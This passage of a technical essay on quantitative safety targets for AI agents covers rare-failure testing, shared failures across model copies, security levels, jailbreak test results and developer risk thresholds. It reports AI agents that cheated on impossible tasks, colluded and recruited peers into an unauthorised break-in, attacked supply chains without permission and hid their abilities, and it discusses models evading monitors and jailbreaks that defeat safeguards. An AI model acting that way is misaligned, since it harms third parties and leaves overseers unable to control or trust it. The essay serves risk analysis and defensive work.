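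Testers can fix this by testing the rare category separately. If the agent completed 3,000 orders for premature babies without a dangerous error, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous errors for that group would be 1 in 1,000. Since the group makes up a thousandth of all orders, those errors would add at most one dangerous order per million to the overall rate. Getting the same assurance from a random sample of all orders would take about three million trials. But separate testing works only for categories that someone has thought of.

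### Starting again after an update

Developers also change models often. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with traditional safety engineering, which focuses on the decision to put a system into service and examines later updates less closely.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much a system's safety record from before an update can count as evidence that the updated system is safe. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its manufacturer then releases a new version. How much farther the car must drive to establish with 95% confidence that the new version is as safe as a human driver depends on how sure the assessor is that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

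| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

An assessor who is 80% sure needs more miles for the new version than the old one needed in total, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison. If the assessor had equally strong grounds for trusting the new version, they could start again from those and would need only 69 million miles.

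Repeating three million simulated orders after each update to a language model might take a few days. The developer cannot repeat a year of use on real wards each time, so developers who update often have to rely more on automated tests than on evidence from practice. A hospital that values its operating record could keep an older version for longer, but it would go without improvements, including safety fixes.

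### Forecasting rare outputs

A model that answers a billion prompts will receive some that are far stranger than any in a test of 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the resulting risk by extrapolation. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so each prompt has some probability, which they call the elicitation probability, of producing a given dangerous output. This probability can be large enough to estimate even when it is far too small for the output to appear in a test.

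The method measures how the highest elicitation probability in the test set grows as the set gets larger. Jones and colleagues fit extreme-value distributions, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a shorter record. In the invented example below, the highest probability grows tenfold each time the number of prompts does.

| Number of prompts | Highest chance that any one of them produces the dangerous output |
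|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The dangerous output would probably not have appeared in the test. With 100,000 trials and no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 30,000 dangerous outputs per billion prompts. The trend in the table suggests there would be just a few. It also shows that some users will send a prompt with a substantial chance of producing one, which can't be seen from an average failure rate.

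The forecast depends on the trend continuing for another factor of 10,000, and nobody can check that without running many more prompts. Butler and Finelli's warning about software reliability models also applies, because a model that fits at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could test the fit of each distribution more thoroughly, and that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates.

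The test prompts must also resemble the ones that users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the prompts from past use or a small trial release. This would work reasonably well for accidental failures on a stable service, but badly if someone published a new way around a model's safeguards and thousands of people copied it the next day, because the earlier prompts would contain nothing like it.

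Developers can also search deliberately for prompts that produce the dangerous output. An hour of searching may find prompts that a year of random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often users will send them. Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep measuring the highest elicitation probability after release, so they can update the forecast as real prompts arrive and intervene before the dangerous output becomes likely.

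## Failures shared by many copies of one model

A test of three million orders can show how rarely one agent fails, but not whether 500 copies would fail on the same day or on different days, or whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes. Both depend on common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once for the same reason.

Engineers usually account for shared failures with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a unit's failures that also affect its backup units. *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, a page by the safety consultancy exida, gives the ranges in IEC 61508 as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as valves.

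Suppose two programs check the hospital agent's orders, and each misses one dangerous order in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If a tenth of the misses are shared, the chance that both miss is

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

or about one in 900. Almost all of this comes from the shared misses, so a third check with the same weakness would improve the figure only to one in 1,000.

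| Share of misses in common (β) | Dangerous orders that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

### Programs written separately

Failures can share a cause even when nothing physical, such as dirt in a pipe, connects them. The usual calculation for a majority vote among separately written programs assumes that programmers who work apart make unrelated mistakes.

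In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

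Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For instance, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

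The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen without any contact between the authors. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible authors whose programs would fail on a given input. For two authors picked at random,

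P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real task.

For example, one dangerous order in 50 might be so unusual that half of all checking programs would miss it, while every program catches the rest. Each program then misses one in 100 on average, as before. Two programs both miss 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 of the dangerous orders, or one in 200. A beta factor of about 50% would give the same result.

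Eckhardt and Lee assumed a spread of difficulty across inputs and calculated that a vote among five versions would make failures about 100 times rarer, compared with more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions failed independently. Voting can also make failures more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of possible programs get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

### A thousand copies

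Copies of one model share the same training, so an order that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. The table compares two groups of 1,000 copies, in which each copy fails on one day in 1,000.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with more than ten failures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
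| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

A pharmacy that can handle ten failures a day would cope easily with the first group. The second group would cause no trouble for nearly three years on average, and would then produce 1,000 failures in one day.

Real copies fall somewhere between the two, depending on what triggers their failures. If the agent miscalculates doses for premature babies, the failures happen on different wards on different days, much as in the first column. If a manufacturer renames a drug and the agent confuses the new name with another, every ward may have the problem on the same morning. A faulty update could have the same effect.

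Running many copies therefore provides less evidence than it seems to. A thousand copies that work for a year without a failure provide 365,000 days of evidence about failures that affect one copy at a time, but only 365 days of evidence about causes that affect every copy at once. By the rule of three, a failure of every copy could still happen as often as once every four months.

### Different models

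A hospital could use different models on different wards, or have one model check another. The benefit depends on how much their errors overlap.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, using AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

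Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. Those that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, which suggests that voting removed almost all failures except those caused by one shared mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs brought less than half the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

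Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a similar concern about ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

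More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the three judges provide as much information as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones.

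Strong models' errors were much less correlated with those of weak models, at only 0.07. But independence helps little if it comes from adding poor judges. The three strong models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a larger group that included weaker models reached 91.5%.

The overlap between models varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found less overlap in reviews, where two reviewers' lists of problems overlapped by 52% if both reviewers were the same model and by 37–46% if they were different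 models.

Choosing a checker from another company is only a weak guarantee that its errors will differ from those of the model it checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors matched those of Google's Gemma more closely than those of a smaller Qwen model.

Suppose the hospital's agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong, and a second model that checks its orders misses one wrong order in 100. If the errors were independent, one order in 100,000 would be wrong and go through. If the second model missed 60% of the agent's mistakes, the figure would be about one in 1,700. The 60% comes from judging written answers and might not hold for medicine orders, so the hospital would have to measure the overlap itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often the checker accepts the worker's wrong outputs,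 because a checker with good overall accuracy can still accept many of them. It adds that a checker is most useful when it reads evidence the worker did not use. If the agent took a patient's weight from an old record, a checker that read the same record could approve the same wrong dose.

A different kind of check can share far fewer of a model's errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents' clinical work. A program that applied fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and together they caught 97%. If the two methods had missed faults independently, they would have caught 1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 96% together, so their misses overlapped no more than chance would predict.

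### Copies that influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and roughly 95% of the agents involved in it were copies of one internal research model.

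Copies can behave alike because they share a disposition. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and began looking for ways to cheat before they had contact with other agents. A beta factor could describe this, since the same training and the same kind of task affected each copy directly.

Once in contact, the agents also gave one another assignments, and some pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task but expected it to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers.

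The beta factor represents joint failures as a fixed share of failures, with an outside cause. It doesn't account for one failure causing another or for how many copies are in contact. An epidemic model comes closer to describing these effects. If each agent that adopts a behaviour brings in r others on average, and r is below 1, a single agent leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − r) agents, including itself. That is two agents when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the behaviour can spread until few agents are left to recruit. Doubling the number of agents each one can reach might double r, even if the AI model is unchanged.

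METR's figures can't distinguish the effects of a shared disposition from those of agents influencing each other, because every agent in its analysis had used the message board. A developer could distinguish them by giving the same tasks to isolated copies and to connected ones. If 5% of the isolated copies broke a rule and 60% of the connected ones did, contact between copies would account for most of the rule-breaking, and tests of single copies would miss it.

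### Correcting every copy at once

A shared fault is also easier to find and correct. If each ward handles 40 high-risk orders a day, a mistake that occurs once in a million orders would appear about once every 68 years on one ward, but about once every 50 days across 500 wards. A single correction could then protect all of them. By contrast, a hospital that discovers one doctor's mistaken belief about a drug still has to find out which other doctors share it. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research model, which took every copy out of use.

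This advantage depends on the fault causing a few visible failures before it causes many. If a renamed drug causes errors in every copy on the same morning, the correction comes too late for that day's patients. A hurried correction can also introduce a new fault into every copy. The hospital can reduce this risk by updating ten wards first and waiting a week before updating the rest.

### Per-copy and fleet-level targets

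A target for each copy does limit the average number of failures. If each of 1,000 copies fails on no more than one day in 1,000, there will be at most one failure a day on average, whether or not the copies tend to fail together. But the average total rises with the number of copies, so someone has to cap that number or tighten the target as it grows.

The aviation target began as a limit for a whole fleet. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) quotes the requirement that catastrophic failures should not be expected "over the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type", which engineers usually translate as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, they would average 0.1 catastrophes of a given kind at that rate. A million copies of an AI agent running continuously would reach 100 million hours in just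 over four days. At the same hourly rate, they would cause almost nine such catastrophes a year.

A per-copy target gives much weaker protection against many failures on one day. If each of N copies has a daily chance r of failing, the chance that at least k of them fail on the same day can be as high as

N × r ÷ k

Suppose a group of hospitals runs one agent on each of its 500 wards and wants at most one day in 10,000 years on which 50 or more agents place dangerous orders. If nobody knows how the failures are related, each agent may place dangerous orders on only one day in 100,000 years. If the failures were independent, each agent could do so about every three weeks and the group would still meet its limit, although its patients would be in great danger. Neither calculation is valid if testers measured each agent's failure rate on isolated copies and the agents can influence one another.

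The IEC 61508 definition of common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen quote in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, covers separate channels of one system. It does not cover the joint failure of agents on different wards, because those agents are not backups for one another.

The hospitals therefore need a target for each copy, to protect the individual patient, and a separate limit on how often many copies may fail together. The second limit could be an F-N line with the number of failed copies in place of deaths. This limit would give developers a reason to release updates in stages, restrict communication between agents and use more than one model. These measures may leave a single copy's failure rate unchanged, in which case they would not help developers meet a per-copy target.

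## Security levels graded by attacker capability

A failure rate describes failures that nobody is trying to cause. Engineers can multiply the probability that pressure rises in a vessel by the probability that the shut-off valve has seized, because the two events are independent. They can't assume independence when an attacker searches for a weakness and keeps exploiting it.

The hospital's monitor misses one dangerous order in fifty, which is a PFD of 0.02. Suppose an employee wants the agent to order a lethal dose and keeps rewording the request. If each new wording has a 2% chance of getting past the monitor, the employee has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Wording that works once will probably work again, so after the first success the PFD for that employee is close to 1. If the employee posts the wording online, the PFD is also close to 1 for everyone who copies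 it, even though the monitor still catches 49 out of 50 ordinary mistakes.

A low failure probability makes an attack more expensive. If an AI service wrongly answers one malicious request in 10,000 and each request costs a penny, an attacker who spends £100 has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If the service also closes an account after 20 refusals, the attacker needs about 500 accounts for the same chance. Closing accounts makes the attack much harder without changing the failure probability per request. Security engineers therefore grade protection by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

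According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 has requirements on malicious action only in the hazard and risk analysis. For anything further, it refers engineers to the security standards in the IEC 62443 series and the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

### Industrial control systems

IEC 62443 covers the computers that run factories, pipelines and power stations. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, a guide to the standard, describes the attacker at each security level by their means, resources, skills and motivation.

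| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Security levels (SLs) are graded by attacker capability rather than failure rate, and SL 3 is unrelated to SIL 3. The PLCnext help site describes a typical SL 1 case as a maintenance worker who ignores the rules for handling data. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends starting at SL 2, because SL 1 covers only casual or coincidental access.

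Engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar risks, then set a target level for each zone and each connection between zones. IEC (2013) gives the minimum requirements for each level. For example, SL 1 requires people to log in, and SL 2 requires each person to have a separate identity. SL 3 adds a second proof of identity for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and SL 4 requires that second proof from everyone.

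Independent bodies check these requirements through certification tests and audits of the installed system; IEC does not certify anything. The checks mainly confirm that the required features are present. A plant could have every SL 3 feature and still be compromised by a moderately skilled attacker who finds a flaw in one of them. As with the development methods for each SIL, nobody has measured how well each list of features works.

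### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as firewalls and smart cards, come closer to measuring attacks. The evaluators' handbook assigns points to an attack based on what it requires. The example below is an invented attack on an encrypted drive.

| Factor | Lowest and highest scores | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0; over six months: 19 | Two weeks | 2 |
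| Expertise | Layperson: 0; experts in several fields: 8 | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; closely guarded secrets: 11 | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0; difficult: 10 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; several custom-built types: 9 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **16** |

The handbook calls a total below 10 "basic", 10–13 "enhanced-basic", 14–19 "moderate" and 20–24 "high". This attack needs moderate potential. If no easier attack works, the drive withstands attackers with enhanced-basic potential but not those with moderate potential or higher.

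An independent laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them with the effort that the claimed level allows. A national body then reviews the work and issues a certificate for one version of the product in a stated configuration. Unlike a list of features, the certificate is evidence that competent people looked for an attack within that level of effort and did not find one.

### Protecting model weights

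A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of protection, each corresponding to an attacker with a given budget.

| RAND level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
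| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, the RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each, and recommends preliminary security measures for each level. RAND does not certify developers, so a company's claim to have reached SL3 rests on its own judgement unless it invites outsiders to test the claim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on weight security in 11 of 12 developers' policies.

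Even the definition of SL5, the highest level, is cautious. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the level as protection that "could plausibly thwart" a priority operation by the most capable states. The document is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard for data centres.

In July 2026, RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give away some insights in a short conversation, so the top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel. The framework describes the security needed to stop each type of attacker but leaves developers to decide which insights warrant it, whereas a SIL also takes into account the harm a failure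 would do.

### Attack effort as a target for misuse

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. A target for misuse could specify the minimum expertise, time and money an attacker would need to get harmful help. The budgets below are invented, and a public body would have to choose the real ones.

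| Harm at stake | Attacker whom the safeguards must withstand |
|---|---|
| Defacing a small website | Someone with an evening and jailbreaks from the internet |
| Shutting down a hospital's computers | A skilled jailbreaker with a month and £10,000 |
| Starting a pandemic | A team of experts with a year and £1 million |

The budget should also reflect what the attacker could do without the model. If a corrupt chemist would sell the same advice for £5,000, raising the cost of a jailbreak from £5,000 to £1 million adds little protection. The safeguards matter most against people who could afford a jailbreak but could not get the help elsewhere.

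Testers would check the target by trying to break the safeguards with the stated budget. Several groups already run such tests. The results below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), Anthropic, the American think tank CNAS's analysis *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), and two posts by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Security Stress Test* (2026) and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

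| Date | System | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | An unnamed model | AISI | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Another unnamed model | AISI | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse in over 7 hours |
| 2025 | Anthropic's prototype safeguard | 183 outside testers | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's later safeguard | Red-teamers | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, but some narrower ones |
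| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | Universal jailbreak for hacking within six hours |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI | Low-skill attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | AISI | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and for long agent tasks within days |
| July 2026 | Four leading models | FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300; Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held |

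The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is about fortyfold, and AISI attributes such gains to extra layers of protection that several companies added. But by the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Most of the progress was in biology, and the same model could be much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of request. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because the model does.

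The later results don't form a trend, because the testers attacked different models, asked for different things and had different tools. Six hours for hacking help in April 2026 does not show a decline from seven hours for biological help in 2025. The wide gap between models in FAR.AI's July test is better evidence, because the conditions were identical.

A higher refusal rate is good news, but it doesn't show how much more an attacker would have to spend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite its lower refusal rate, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, perhaps because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

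### How a rating can fail

Finding a jailbreak can take far more effort than using it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and 1,000 people then copy it, the average is 25 seconds per person. AISI's ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. A jailbreak published for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model unchanged. A target therefore needs separate figures for the first attacker and for those who follow.

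In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a model guided a layperson through the attack on the encrypted drive, the attack would lose its six points for expertise on the Common Criteria scale, and its total would fall from 16 to 10. If someone also published the restricted documents and a program that completed the attack in a day, the total would fall to 5. The attack would then require only basic potential instead of moderate, even though the drive itself had not changed.

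Testers can also miss a whole class of attack. A month after the January result in the table, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 1,700 hours had been a fair measure of the attacks people were trying at the time. Similarly, a laboratory could block all 38 routes RAND identified for stealing its weights and still lose them by a route RAND did not identify.

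Releasing a model's weights removes most safeguards. AISI found that people can cheaply strip a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't correct copies that others already hold. Removing dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that an attacker might be able to undo it with further training.

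### Rating again

A developer can reply that a security level was always meant to be temporary. It could be dated and set to expire, and testers could repeat the assessment whenever a new kind of attack appears. OpenAI already tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier periods and runs new automated attacks. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can make a correction within days of a lower rating.

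The danger of a jailbreak can fall as well. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and obtain. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores 0.

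There was no agreed scale in June 2026, when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government imposed export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same software flaws, which would mean a low score for capability gain. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

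Anthropic had a financial interest in a low score, although government researchers agreed that its safeguards were strong. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and set their own deadlines for corrections. A common scale would help both sides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one in November, which Ferreira (2026) describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale would still need an assessor whom the developer can't overrule, as the Common Criteria have.

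Rating again does not undo past harm or recall released weights. It is most useful when a safeguard only has to last for a limited time. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply. During that period, a hospital can fix its software or a government can stockpile vaccines. The buffer may be short for hacking, since AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Safeguards that hold for a year on a closed model are much less useful if an open model offers the same help after six months.

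### A model as an unreliable part or an attacker

The attacker might also be the model itself, if training has given it a goal that its developer did not intend. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects people from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile people or conditions, and considers safety methods better suited to harm that a model causes. That is a reason to treat the model as an unreliable component. But a monitor is also a system that needs protection, and a model trying to get past it is a hostile element in the monitor's environment.

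The hospital's risk estimate depends heavily on whether it treats the agent as an unreliable part or as an attacker. If the agent only makes ordinary mistakes, about 0.03 dangerous orders a year get past the monitor. An agent that wanted to cause harm would choose the orders that the monitor misses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has such a goal and could get all 40 of one day's high-risk orders past the monitor. The expected number of dangerous orders that day is then 0.4, about as many as ordinary mistakes would cause in 13 years. Halving the agent's ordinary error rate would not reduce this number.

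The evidence for treating current models as attackers is mixed. AISI searched over 2,700 of its test transcripts for models planning to underperform on purpose and found none. It also found that monitors sometimes struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from honest mistakes, so the search could have missed some cases. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

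A model might do this only to finish its task, without any lasting hostile goal. Whatever its motive, the target should depend on whether its failures follow the weaknesses in the safeguards. A developer could test this by swapping the monitor for one that misses just as many orders but different ones. If the dangerous orders stay the same, the model is behaving like an unreliable part, but if they shift towards those the new monitor misses, it is behaving like an attacker.

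An unreliable part needs a maximum failure rate, but against an attacker the target applies to the safeguards. For example, testers might give copies of the agent a full description of the monitor and 10,000 attempts to get an overdose through, and the monitor would pass only if every attempt failed. Unlike a bank, the developer can test its defences against the actual attacker as often as it likes, but the agent may not try its hardest. AISI has confirmed that models can hide their abilities when told to, so testers might have to train a copy to attack. They would also have to repeat the test for each more capable model, even if its ordinary error rate had fallen.

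Treating every agent as an attacker would be expensive, and there is little reason to do it for an agent too weak to defeat its monitor. For a capable agent, the hospital needs both targets. The pharmacy's dose limit helps with both because it blocks an overdose whether it is accidental or intended. But if the limit depends on the patient's recorded weight, an agent that can edit the record could get past the limit every time. Counting the agent's past mistakes would not reveal this weakness, so the hospital should not let the agent change the recorded weight.

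## The thresholds AI developers and legislators use now

Before a hospital decides what its agent may do on the ward, the developer has already decided whether to train the model, whether to release it, and what safeguards to release it with. Developers and legislators use three kinds of threshold for these earlier decisions.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Developers can forecast the count before training starts, but the count is a poor guide to danger. Two models with the same count can differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a weapon, and better training methods let later models reach the same ability with fewer operations.

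Capability thresholds and risk thresholds are more closely tied to the harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, defines capability thresholds by abilities that matter in a particular threat scenario and risk thresholds by a quantity such as the likelihood or severity of an outcome. For example, a capability threshold could be that the model can guide a novice through making a known virus, and a risk threshold could be that the model adds no more than one attack in 1,000 years.

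### Using one threshold to set another

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first set a limit on risk, then work out which capabilities would push risk past it, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. Compute serves only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. That is 0.001 attacks a year. A regulator decides that a model may add at most another 0.001. A model that doubles each person's chance uses up the whole allowance, so doubling becomes the capability threshold. A model that multiplies the chance by ten would add 0.009 attacks a year, so it needs safeguards that fail against at most

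0.001 ÷ 0.009 = 0.11

or one in nine of these people. This is the same division that gives a safety function its PFD.

The answer depends on guesses. If 100 people a year tried instead of 1,000, the same allowance would permit an elevenfold increase in each person's chance of success. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them alone. They would give risk thresholds more weight if risk estimates became more reliable.

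Even a rough risk threshold puts the risks of hacking and biological weapons on one scale, so a company is less likely to guard strictly against one and loosely against the other by accident. It also makes the company commit to a limit before seeing the result. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict if few attackers could get access to the model.

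At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies could define these thresholds in terms of capabilities, risk estimates or something else, and most have chosen capabilities.

### What the companies' tiers contain

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, including for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for each main risk.

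| Tier | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks less well than an expert, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Does an expert's work on long tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of test |
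| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself | Surpasses the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

Before a release, OpenAI runs tests as proxies for these descriptions. If a model reaches a preset score, the company looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats a test result as a lower bound on ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out.

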